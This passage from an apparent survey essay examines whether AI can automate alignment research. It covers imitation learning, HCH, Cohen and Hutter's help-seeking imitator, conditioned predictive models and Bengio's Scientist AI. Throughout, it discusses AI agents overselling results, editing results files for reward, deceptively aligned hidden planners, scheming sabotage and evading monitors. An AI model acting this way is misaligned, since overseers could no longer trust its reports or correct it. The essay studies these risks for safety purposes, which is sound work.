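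His evidence is mostly personal experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He also uses models in unusual ways, often leaving them to run unattended on very difficult tasks that are hard to check, and he expects fewer problems in ordinary programming. But alignment research includes many tasks like these. In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the LessWrong forum, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to what they saw as the essay's "missing mood", but not to its particular claims.

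Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that, on tasks like his, these problems will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result. Companies lose money when a model leaves a customer's software unfinished, so they have a stronger reason to fix that than to fix a weak argument about a future model's motives, which they may not notice.

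*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI that mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but its drive to score well makes its safety work too sloppy to reduce the risk from later systems. Such an AI fits neither half of Yudkowsky's dilemma, and the essay considers the scenario somewhat similar to the current situation. It proposes using a small amount of resources to satisfy that drive, so that the AI has less reason to cheat. Once satisfied, the AI might make less effort, or more ambitious goals might come to dominate its behaviour.

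*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that current alignment isn't good enough for an automated researcher to take over alignment research. It says one clever idea won't be enough, and that the field needs ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and control of large groups of agents. Agents supervised by humans could do much of the experimental work this requires. A scheming agent could also sabotage alignment research, a separate danger from the overselling that Greenblatt describes.

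### Can alignment research keep up?

Even an honest and capable automated researcher could arrive too late. If agents speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, developers may build each new system before they know how to make it safe. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI research suits automation because people can verify the results fairly well, and agents can keep trying to improve various measures.

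*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, originally a note for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that alignment research may lack safe feedback of this kind. In many fields, the most direct test is also the most dangerous. For example, giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works, but the patient may die, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but the result may not carry over to people.

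Suppose a developer wants an AI that is good at making money. The developer could train it to trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally to run a company and raise the company's value by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but the developer can usually survive a failure and try again. The developer can get feedback on some fuzzy tasks in the same way. A document about company culture is hard to score, but the developer can see whether profits rise after the company adopts it. A good idea for improving AI capabilities should eventually raise benchmark scores.

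The most direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned would be to deploy it, and a failure might leave no second attempt. An agent might learn to do well on safer, indirect tests without making the next system any safer. The note claims only that collecting feedback on capabilities is much less dangerous than collecting it on alignment, since capabilities research could still produce a misaligned system.

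One of Carlsmith's readers goes further, arguing that if capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, hard work on automating alignment can't remove the disadvantage, so society may need laws or social pressure to slow capabilities down. Carlsmith largely agrees, and considers such restraint extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds.

One reply to the argument about unsafe tests is that AI progress has been fast but fairly continuous. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, testing the current model should provide a lot of evidence about the next one. This is a good reason to prefer small steps, but a small gain in capability can still make a new kind of behaviour possible, such as getting past a monitor that used to catch the model.

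A related reply is that developers have already learned from many failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Learning this way works only while the failures are survivable.

Another reply is that human researchers also struggle to make progress without a measurable goal. This is a fair objection to blaming automation, but timing is still a problem because agents could speed up measurable work on capabilities while alignment research remained slow.

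The disagreement is partly about whether researchers can find an equivalent of animal studies and small clinical trials, meaning tests that are fairly safe but still informative about much more capable systems. Weak-to-strong supervision and models with planted flaws are attempts at such tests. The note also points out that "as fast as" is an imprecise standard, since alignment and capabilities research have no common unit of progress. Developers need to be able to align a system of a given capability by the time it exists, and this might take less research than capabilities, or far more.

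In August 2026 Christiano guessed a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. He says his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover happens to be similar, but the two are separate. A takeover could happen even if existing methods were adequate in principle, because developers might apply them badly, and it could be avoided even if those methods broke down, because researchers might find something else in time.

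Christiano doubts that future researchers with AI assistants would necessarily find that alternative. He expects that even successful efforts to hold back dangerous systems would probably delay them by months or years, not decades. During that time people would be busy with urgent threats, and AI's conceptual research might remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. Even if the AIs produced a real solution in an unfamiliar area, people might not understand it quickly enough to trust and use it. He therefore thinks people should look for new approaches now, while they still have time to think.

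## Would imitating human researchers be a safe substitute?

Greenblatt suspects that agents oversell their research because training rewards them for appearing to succeed. A developer could avoid this by training a system only to imitate a good researcher. If the system copied her well enough, it would be about as safe as she is, and the developer could run thousands of copies at many times her speed. People would still have to decide whether to trust thousands of copies of her with alignment research, but they have more experience judging people than judging AI agents.

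In imitation learning, the developer records the situations that a demonstrator faced and what she did in each. The learner gives a probability π(a | h) to each action a that she might take after a history h, meaning everything that has happened so far. Training then reduces

loss = −Σ log π(a | h)

where the sum runs over her recorded choices. The loss is low when the learner gave a high probability to what she actually did. Reinforcement learning instead favours whatever brings the highest expected reward, whether or not any person would do it.

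Suppose a researcher whose experiment has failed reports the failure 70% of the time and reruns the experiment 30% of the time. A perfect imitator would match those proportions, even if reporting were always the better choice. It would never edit the results file, because she never does, whereas an agent rewarded for positive results might learn to edit it.

Pretraining a language model is a kind of imitation learning, but the model learns to imitate everyone whose text the developer collected. Later reward training makes it behave less like those people.

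### A person who consults copies of himself

Running an imitation of a single researcher faster doesn't give it abilities she lacks. In 2016, Christiano proposed a way to get more out of imitation, in a post he later republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He imagined a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best precise definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment".

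For example, suppose Hugh has an hour to work out how likely it is that a model is dishonest, given that it passed an honesty test. He asks one copy how common dishonest models are among those with similar training, and another how often a dishonest model passes the test. The second copy can't read all the relevant transcripts in an hour, so he divides them among ten more copies and adds up their counts. The answers come back as 10% and 30%. If honest models always pass, Hugh can calculate

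P(dishonest | passed) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%

Nobody has worked for more than an hour, but the answer draws on thirteen hours of work. If each copy consulted three others, down to five levels below Hugh, the answer would draw on 364 hours. But if Hugh doesn't think to ask whether the model could have recognised the test, his copies may well not either.

It is unclear how much hard research people can divide up in this way. They can easily split up the reading of transcripts, and many proofs and programs. A problem that takes months of study to understand is harder to divide, because each copy has only an hour and whatever the others have written down. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar difficulty for language models in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He writes that if a woman who had taught herself linear algebra could send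 her notes to her past self, the past self would still need weeks to learn the subject.

Christiano's definition doesn't limit each copy to an hour, so each could work for a year. But the developer would then need a system that imitates a year of someone's learning, which is much harder than imitating an hour of their work.

Christiano was unsure how capable a real version would be. It would replace the perfect copies with a predictor's guesses about what Hugh would say after consulting the predictor, so it couldn't be more capable than the predictor, and he suspected it would probably be less capable. He thought a version trained to maximise Hugh's evaluations could probably match the underlying system, but that brings back training for reward. He also expected that a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

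The definition may also fail to specify a single machine. In a comment on the post, cousin_it points out that several machines may satisfy it, some of them weird. For instance, if a certain paragraph were so persuasive that Hugh would always copy it into his answer, a machine that always included the paragraph would satisfy the definition, because it would answer just as Hugh would if he consulted it. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by starting with Hugh alone and adding a fixed number of levels, although a persuasive wrong answer could still spread between levels.

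### An imitator that asks for help

HCH assumes that somebody can build a good imitator, but an imitator might do serious harm while it is still learning. Most guarantees about imitation learning assume that the world restarts after each attempt, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. A researcher who has published dangerous information can't restart. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for a world that never restarts. It works as follows:

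1. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, then rescales the weights.
3. It ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all those above it.
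4. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives.
5. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it uses what is left over as the probability of asking the demonstrator to choose.

This answers a common worry about imitation. One of the candidates might be a hidden planner, which predicts the demonstrator perfectly until a moment when a wrong prediction would serve some goal of its own. Alignment researchers call such a thing a mesa-optimizer. Suppose the imitator is deciding what to do about the failed experiment, and candidate A is the true model of the researcher:

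| | Report the failure | Rerun | Edit the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (true) | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Candidate B | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Candidate C (hidden planner) | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Lowest | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The imitator reports 5% of the time, reruns 5% and asks the researcher 90%. Without C, it would have asked only 10% of the time. It never edits the results, however much weight the planner has, because the true model assigns that action zero probability. If the imitator asks and the researcher reports the failure, C's weight falls by a factor of 14 relative to A's.

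Everything depends on the true model being on the list, and on w, its weight at the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the candidates the imitator keeps, forever, with probability at least 1 − α/w. The developer therefore has to make α much smaller than w. If θ is the chance of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, they also prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

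Because this sum is finite, the chance that the imitator asks must fall towards zero, although it may never stop asking altogether. Its own choices also converge on the demonstrator's, as long as the true model stays among the candidates.

The most important theorem for safety says that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator making every decision, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. This holds even if nobody has listed the possible disasters in advance. But the bound on the imitator's risk shrinks much more slowly than the demonstrator's risk, so an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator could be far more likely under the imitator. The theorem also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, which might be false if colleagues treated a paper differently because an AI had written it.

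Cohen and colleagues tested the design on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all the candidates started with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could ask for help at every step for longer than the universe has existed without exceeding the limit. The theorem shows that such an imitator eventually needs little help, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of when.

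The assumption that the list contains the true model is also a serious weakness. No program is likely to describe a researcher exactly, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is infeasible in many contexts. They think a close approximation might be enough, but they haven't proved it.

When Cohen presented the result to alignment researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter worried that the imitator might have to ask too many questions. If wrong candidates take turns disagreeing with the true one, the imitator has to ask about as many questions as there are candidates. The true model's starting weight could be less than 2^(−10^14), which would make that number absurdly large. Cohen replied that such a case was unrealistic at the start, because at least half of the competing candidates would probably fail to predict even one ordinary paragraph.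 Once the imitator had eliminated the incompetent candidates, the important quantity would be the treacherous candidates' weight relative to the true one's.

Another commenter sketched a different method for the simple case where people behave predictably. It needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where ε is the total starting weight of the treacherous candidates and δ is a lower limit on the true candidate's starting weight. The first commenter accepted this, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean at least 10³⁰ questions. They also asked whether an imitator could safely stop and wait for an answer, since many aligned systems might stop at the same time.

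### Would hidden planners arise at all?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that hidden planners are unlikely candidates in the first place, in which case these objections would matter less. Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator towards imitating well. They think anyone who predicts the opposite needs a careful argument, and they reject six existing ones.

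One of the six arguments, which Christiano made in 2016, bears directly on the ratio of treacherous to true candidates. A predictor might consider that intelligent beings in another world are generating the data. These beings would reproduce the demonstrator's past behaviour so that the predictor took them seriously, then slip in a well-timed mistake that served their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth exploiting, and that it would be simpler for a predictor to assume the data come from one of those worlds, without the beings. Christiano considers his own argument only possibly correct.

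A more familiar argument is about deceptive alignment, in which part of the network might develop its own goal, imitate people during training so that training doesn't change it, and pursue the goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, to plan this, the hidden part would need to believe that its choices affect a world that lasts beyond the next adjustment to its weights, and nothing in imitation training requires that belief. Second, the hidden part's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would do that just as well, so training should tend to replace the hidden part with one. They admit that the second reply depends on how developers build the network and is not conclusive.

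Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to make plans. Cohen and Hutter accept that it must contain some planning ability, but they distinguish calculating a plan from carrying it out. A network might calculate which emails somebody would send to order a computer without sending any of them.

One critic rejects the first step of the main argument. Nobody has ever controlled humanity, but he argues that this doesn't show what people would do if they could, and some might well seize the chance. A defender replies that hardly anyone would want extinction, and that there would probably be many imitators, none of which would suddenly become all-powerful. The critic agrees that imitation is probably safe, but his reason is that he doubts it would give an AI enormous power. If that is the reason, imitation is safe partly because it is limited,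 and the same limits may keep it from producing the excellent research the plan needs.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is also narrower than automated alignment research requires. An imitator that never harms anyone could still copy a careless researcher and write a flawed safety assessment for a system that harms people.

### Small errors in long projects

Imitation also has to stay accurate for a long time. If an imitator has a 0.1% chance at each step of doing something the researcher wouldn't have done, it has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of finishing a 1,000-step project without doing so. Reducing the error rate to 0.01% per step would raise that chance to about 90%.

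Many deviations would be harmless, but some can lead to situations the researcher never faced. Suppose the imitator swaps two columns of data, a mistake she never makes. Her records won't show how she would notice the error, so the imitator may make further mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues cite the classic bound on this problem, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010. Let ε now be the chance of an error per step in the situations the demonstrator reaches, and T the number of steps. A first error can happen at any of the T steps, with a chance of about ε each time. In the worst case every later step is also wrong, which makes at most T errors. The expected number of errors is therefore at most

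T × ε × T = T²ε

Ross and Bagnell's bound on an imitator's errors grows with the square of the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, it allows up to 10 errors in a 100-step project. In a 1,000-step project it allows 1,000 errors, one for every step, so it guarantees nothing. Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that, when mistakes are recoverable, reduces the bound to about the error rate times the number of steps, or roughly one error in 1,000 steps.

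Researchers can recover from some mistakes by repeating an experiment that gives a strange result, but they are less likely to notice mistakes that make a result look better. The imitator that asks for help should do better here, since its candidates will often disagree about unfamiliar situations, but somebody has to be available to answer.

### How capable could an imitator be?

A perfect imitator of a researcher would copy her mistakes and the limits of her skill. Developers could run many copies and imitate many people, which might produce more good research than any one person could. But if everyone in the field shared a blind spot, the copies would presumably share it too.

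Training data is also a problem, because the internet contains many published papers but few records of how good researchers chose their questions or why they abandoned ideas. The agents in the Kirgis study handled these decisions badly. A developer could record researchers' screens and ask them to explain their choices, but this would still miss much of their thinking.

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a system that learns to predict text isn't limited to human ability. A writer can pick two prime numbers, 83 and 97, and multiply them to get 8,051. If the text gives 8,051 before the primes, a predictor has to factor it to predict them. Factoring is easy for numbers of this size, but far harder than multiplying when the primes are much larger. Similarly, a scientist writes down the results of an experiment after running it, while a predictor would have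 to work them out in advance. People also spend hours writing a passage that the model has to predict with limited computation for each word.

Even predicting human errors can take great ability. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows a man well enough to guess which mistakes he will make and include them in her performance, though she isn't necessarily as error-prone as he is. Yudkowsky concludes that models that learn to make such predictions probably won't think as humans do.

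Critics in the discussion accept that the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. They object that this fact about the task doesn't show what a trained network will be like. A network can do the task imperfectly, and it can predict most text well without factoring huge numbers. One critic also notes that the question has become less relevant because developers now use synthetic data and other kinds of training.

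If Yudkowsky is right, an imitator could be more capable than the researcher it imitates without doing better research. A good predictor asked to continue her work would still write what she would have written, including her mistakes. The hidden ability would also weaken the idea that a system that behaves like a person must be like one inside. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about what the system does, so it doesn't depend on that idea, but it does require the system to keep behaving like a person in situations that weren't in the training data.

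Byrnes doubts that imitation can reproduce the way people arrive at new ideas. His example is a network, similar to a language model, that learns to imitate another program teaching itself an Atari game over a million steps. The program improves by changing its weights. The imitator's weights are fixed once training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in the temporary numbers it computes while running. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, although an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it.

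By the same reasoning, he expects a language model to be good at imitating a man called Joe, either as Joe is today or after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. He doesn't expect it to imitate the learning itself well enough to replace someone who spends years building a new field. HCH would have the same problem if each copy were a snapshot of Hugh.

Byrnes proposes training a model on text that contains nothing about linear algebra, giving it some linear algebra textbooks to read, and seeing whether it can extend the subject without any change to its weights. He is confident that it would fail, but nobody has run the experiment. A commenter thinks a model might succeed by writing explanations for itself and building on them, as reasoning models already do to some extent. Byrnes replies that these notes would only be more textbook material, which the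 model must understand with the same weights. The commenter also points out that automating AI research might not require concepts as new as those of linear algebra once were, because the field already has well-developed ones.

The mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 don't settle this disagreement, because Byrnes allows that models can combine known ideas in new ways, and reward training may well have contributed to the results. He also says his argument shows only that language models wouldn't learn through imitation how to keep learning, not that they can't reach superintelligence. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers consider the inability to keep learning a big roadblock for current models.

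Developers could give an imitator another way to learn. But suppose they start with a faithful copy of a researcher who always reports her failed experiments, then train it to get papers accepted. It might learn to leave out the failures, and then developers could no longer argue that it is safe because it does what she would do.

A common safeguard is to penalise the system for moving too far from the original predictive model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this doesn't reliably control a very capable agent if the original model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. Such a predictor weighs many candidate models, as the imitator above does. They propose using the imitator that asks for help instead, but so far it can only be approximated because running it exactly takes too much computation.

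## What happens when a predictive model is asked for future research?

A model that imitates today's researchers can't do much better than they do, but a predictive model might, because it can also predict what researchers who don't exist yet would write. A developer could write a title page for an outstanding alignment paper dated 2035 and have the model continue from there. To continue it well, the model has to work out what such a paper would contain.

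The pseudonymous writer janus explained the thinking behind this idea in a 2022 essay, "Simulators", which argues that a language model is less like an agent than like the laws of physics. Those laws apply equally to a kind person, a cruel one and a rock. Similarly, a model can continue the words of an honest character or a liar without sharing the aims of either.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a plan. It examines what a developer could safely do with a powerful predictor without a way to read out what it knows, using alignment research as the main example. Hubinger and colleagues hope the plan would work up to a level they call "max human", meaning anything a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Unlike pure imitation, this includes work that no researcher in the training data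 could have produced.

### Choosing the context

A developer conditions the model by supplying text, and the model predicts what would come next if that text really existed. But she can condition only on observations. For example, she can supply a news report that every AI company has closed, but she can't make the model treat the closures as fact, because the report might be false.

Small changes to the context can change what a model writes. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they labelled the document a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction claiming to present a solution. The label made that claim more likely, but this isn't evidence that the model had a solution, or even that the text was its best attempt.

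A model that has seen only past text may also treat a paper dated 2035 as present-day fiction. An older OpenAI model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022. It was inconsistent, and could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Training on documents in date order might help, and so might attaching the true date and web address to every training document. The developer could also give the model more observations about the paper, for example that it didn't appear on 1 April and that several alignment researchers have signed statements endorsing it.

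### Who wrote the paper?

Those observations help to rule out jokes, but they don't show whether a human or an AI wrote the paper. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly had human players in 1990 and a computer player by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same to happen with research, so the better the paper a developer asks for, the more likely the model is to predict an AI author.

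Suppose, for illustration, that AIs write 10% of alignment papers in the model's version of 2035, and that an AI's paper is 20 times as likely as a person's to reach the required quality. By Bayes' rule,

P(AI author | required quality) = (0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9) ≈ 69%

The 10% may well be too low, because agents already do so much research. If AIs wrote half the papers, the answer would be 95%. GPT-3.5 ended a short essay on the future of AI with "This article was written by an AI writer," which was an early hint of the problem. It is weak evidence, because the model's later training may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

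An AI author might be aligned. If a quarter of AI authors were misaligned, the chance of getting a paper by a misaligned AI would be about 17%. But the developer couldn't easily tell whether she had one, because she can only condition on signs of quality, such as expert approval, and a misaligned AI might be better at winning approval than an honest researcher. It might also publish work designed to manipulate anyone who later reads a prediction of it.

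A model that predicts what a malign superintelligence would write can be dangerous without being superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing her best at the same task. Her advice would be unsafe to follow even though she has only human intelligence.

The plan therefore risks being circular. Predictions of future research are probably safe to use if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in the future, but dangerous if they are likely to exist. Without a way around this, the method works mainly in cases where people would have been safe anyway.

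### What the fixes cost

The obvious fix is to describe a world with fewer AI authors. These invented numbers show how the options compare:

| Paper requested | Share of papers by AIs | AI advantage in reaching the quality | Chance of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, 2035 | 10% | 20 times | 69% |
| Outstanding, next year | 1% | 20 times | 17% |
| Outstanding, next year, with human success less likely | 1% | 200 times | 67% |
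| Merely good, 2035 | 10% | 2 times | 18% |
| Outstanding, 2035, after AI progress stopped | 0.1% | 20 times | 2% |

If the model is asked for a paper from a nearer date, there will be fewer AIs by then, but people will also have less time to produce something outstanding. If the shorter time makes a human success ten times less likely, nearly all the benefit of the nearer date disappears. Asking for a merely good paper instead of an outstanding one also reduces the risk, but the developer gets a weaker paper.

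Stopping AI progress looks like the best option in the table. Hubinger and colleagues suggest contexts in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or even in which a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to carry on for a long time. These researchers would presumably have few advanced models to experiment on, so their work might be mostly theoretical.

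Such unlikely stories also create a new risk. The model may give some probability q to the idea that a malign superintelligence already exists and can fake whatever the developer describes. If c is the probability of those observations without such an AI, then

P(malign AI already exists | observations) = q / (q + (1 − q)c)

If q is 1 in 10,000 and c is 1 in 100, the probability is about 1%. It rises to 50% if c is also 1 in 10,000, and to 99% if c is 1 in a million. Past a certain point, adding details to rule out AI authors raises the probability the model assigns to an AI being behind everything.

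Training only on older text would lower q, because a secret superintelligence was less plausible in the past. But the developer would lose a lot of data, including most of what people have learned about the systems they now need to align.

A developer could also divide the research into pieces and request each in a separate run that covers only a short period. But if each run has an independent 1% chance of a misaligned author, 100 runs have a 63% chance of including at least one. The developer also can't safely feed one run's results into the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is suspicious. That restriction rules out most schemes that resemble HCH.

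Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach the model to predict only human writing, but some AI text would probably get through, and a malign AI could manipulate a person into writing what it wanted. The developer could instead describe a world whose AIs are well aligned, but she would need to know which alignment method to mention, and if she knew that, she could try it directly. She could still describe a world with better testing and more cooperation between companies than the real one.

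The most practical advice from Hubinger and colleagues is to ask for no more than the model can deliver. A developer would start with ordinary contexts, move gradually to less likely ones, and stop when the research stopped improving, since going further would only add risk. This could suit an early automated researcher that only has to match human experts, but the developer wouldn't get the brilliant paper from 2035 unless the model could have written it anyway.

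### Predictions that affect their own outcome

A prediction can also change what it predicts. Suppose investors follow a model's forecasts about a company's shares. If the model gives a 20% chance of a fall, they keep their shares, and the price falls 20% of the time. If it gives a 99% chance, they sell, and the price falls 99% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their expected squared errors differ:

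- The calm forecast has an error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- The crash forecast has an error of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01.

A model that chose the forecast with the smallest error would forecast the crash. Training on old text neither encourages nor discourages this, because the model's forecasts never affected that text, so its behaviour in training doesn't show what it will do once people act on its forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this because very predictable worlds are often bad. Dead people, for instance, are easier to predict than living ones. If people ignore forecasts of bad outcomes, the model might forecast futures that look good to them but aren't.

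One remedy is to have the model predict a world in which nobody reads its forecast. People could commit to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, then ask the model to predict what happens in that case. However, other AIs might guess what the forecast would have been and act on the guess. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably can't contain any powerful AIs, which brings back the drawbacks of stopping AI progress.

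Hubinger and colleagues also worry about "anthropic capture", in which a predictor comes to treat its training data as the product of a simulation. Its best prediction might then be whatever the people or AIs running the simulation would do next. A future malign AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor's situation. Christiano makes a similar argument about beings in another world who supply a predictor's data. The developer can't rule out anthropic capture by choosing a better context, because any observation she describes could also occur in a simulation.

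To avoid this, the model would have to consider only physical sources for its data, such as certain websites between certain years. Hubinger and colleagues think predictors are less likely than other systems to develop hidden goals, because prediction is a simple goal to learn. But the simplest predictor may be one that considers every possible source of its data, including simulations. So a preference for simple solutions in training could make hidden goals less likely but anthropic capture more likely. Anthropic capture is a much more speculative worry than the AI-author problem, which only requires a model to learn that AIs write papers.

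### Are heavily trained models still predictors?

All of this assumes the model is still mainly a predictor when people use it. In 2023, pretraining used most of the computing power, and Hubinger and colleagues thought later training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. They thought it plausible but uncertain that reinforcement learning from human feedback only conditions the predictor, much as a well-chosen context does.

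There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously when developers penalise a model for moving too far from the original predictor. If π₀(x) is the probability the original gave to an output x, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But this conditioning can still produce very bad behaviour. Suppose a model leaves a failed experiment out of its report 10% of the time, and a careless scorer gives 1 point for leaving it out and 0 for including it. With β at 0.5, the ideal result leaves it out 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, that rises to more than 99.9%.

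Training may also fail to produce this ideal result. Reinforcement learning might keep only the planning machinery that a predictor uses to predict people.

Some of the 2026 evidence supports treating language models as predictors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It draws on evidence about models' behaviour, how their training generalises, and studies of their internals. If this is right, a chatbot is still a predictor in an important sense, but the character it predicts is an AI, and Hubinger and colleagues wanted developers to avoid having models predict AIs.

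Text about AIs in a model's training data might affect how the model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AIs made the models behave noticeably worse. Extra documents about aligned AIs reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

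In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment training, in which they trained models on synthetic documents about the specification for the models' own behaviour. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents described.

These experiments show that descriptions of AIs can influence what a model becomes. They don't show that the finished model only predicts text, because an agent could also get its goals from its training text.

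Anthropic raises two doubts about the persona model. Post-training might give a model goals of its own, separate from those of any character it plays. More intensive post-training might also make future models less like characters, and the scale of post-training already increased substantially during 2025. The cheating and overselling that researchers see in current agents look more like habits learned from rewards than attempts to predict what a good researcher would do. Supporters could reply that training has selected a character who cheats, but the persona model becomes hard to refute if some character can explain any behaviour.

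Anyone who wants to try the 2023 plan in its original form should probably use a model that has had only pretraining. Such a model would lack whatever research skills come from reinforcement learning, which is a considerable drawback when the aim is excellent research.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, whom The Logic describes as the world's most-cited computer scientist, wants to build a different kind of predictor. He and his colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) under the name Scientist AI. It would estimate what is true instead of what somebody would write, and it would have no goals of its own. One of its intended uses is to help researchers build more capable AIs safely. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in more detail:

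1. A program rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. "This method prevents deception" becomes "these authors claimed that this method prevents deception", with the source and date. Measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts.
2. A component called the Explainer proposes hypotheses that might account for each claim, always including the hypothesis that the claim is true.
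3. The Predictor gives each hypothesis a probability. Training moves these probabilities towards the ones Bayes' rule would give from a fixed set of data, and it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers.
4. Separate code decides whether to release an answer. It withholds the answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

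Suppose 20% of new methods for preventing deception work, and researchers claim success for 90% of those that work and 40% of those that don't. After reading such a claim, the Predictor should give a probability of

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36%

An ordinary text predictor asked to continue the paper would probably write as though the method worked. The Scientist AI would instead answer a question about the method itself, which is what a safety assessment needs. It wouldn't have to predict who might write the next paragraph, so it would largely avoid the AI-author problem.

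A system that only gives probabilities wouldn't do research by itself. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, therefore plans to combine a generator of ideas with a neutral estimator that judges them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also proposes using the system to check other AI agents' actions and block harmful ones.

The design deals with self-fulfilling forecasts by having the Predictor work out what would follow from each forecast people might release. If several would come true, as in the shares example, the separate code chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect. Someone still has to decide which outcome is better.

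### Would it be safe?

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much even with the safeguard in place:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

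They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm requires it to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

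The errors might well be correlated. A Predictor that underestimated one kind of psychological harm could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1% of the Predictors in some group had this flaw, R would be at least 1%. Training should reduce this risk because the design requires it to include questions about harm, but those questions would have to cover the kind of harm the Predictor would otherwise underestimate.

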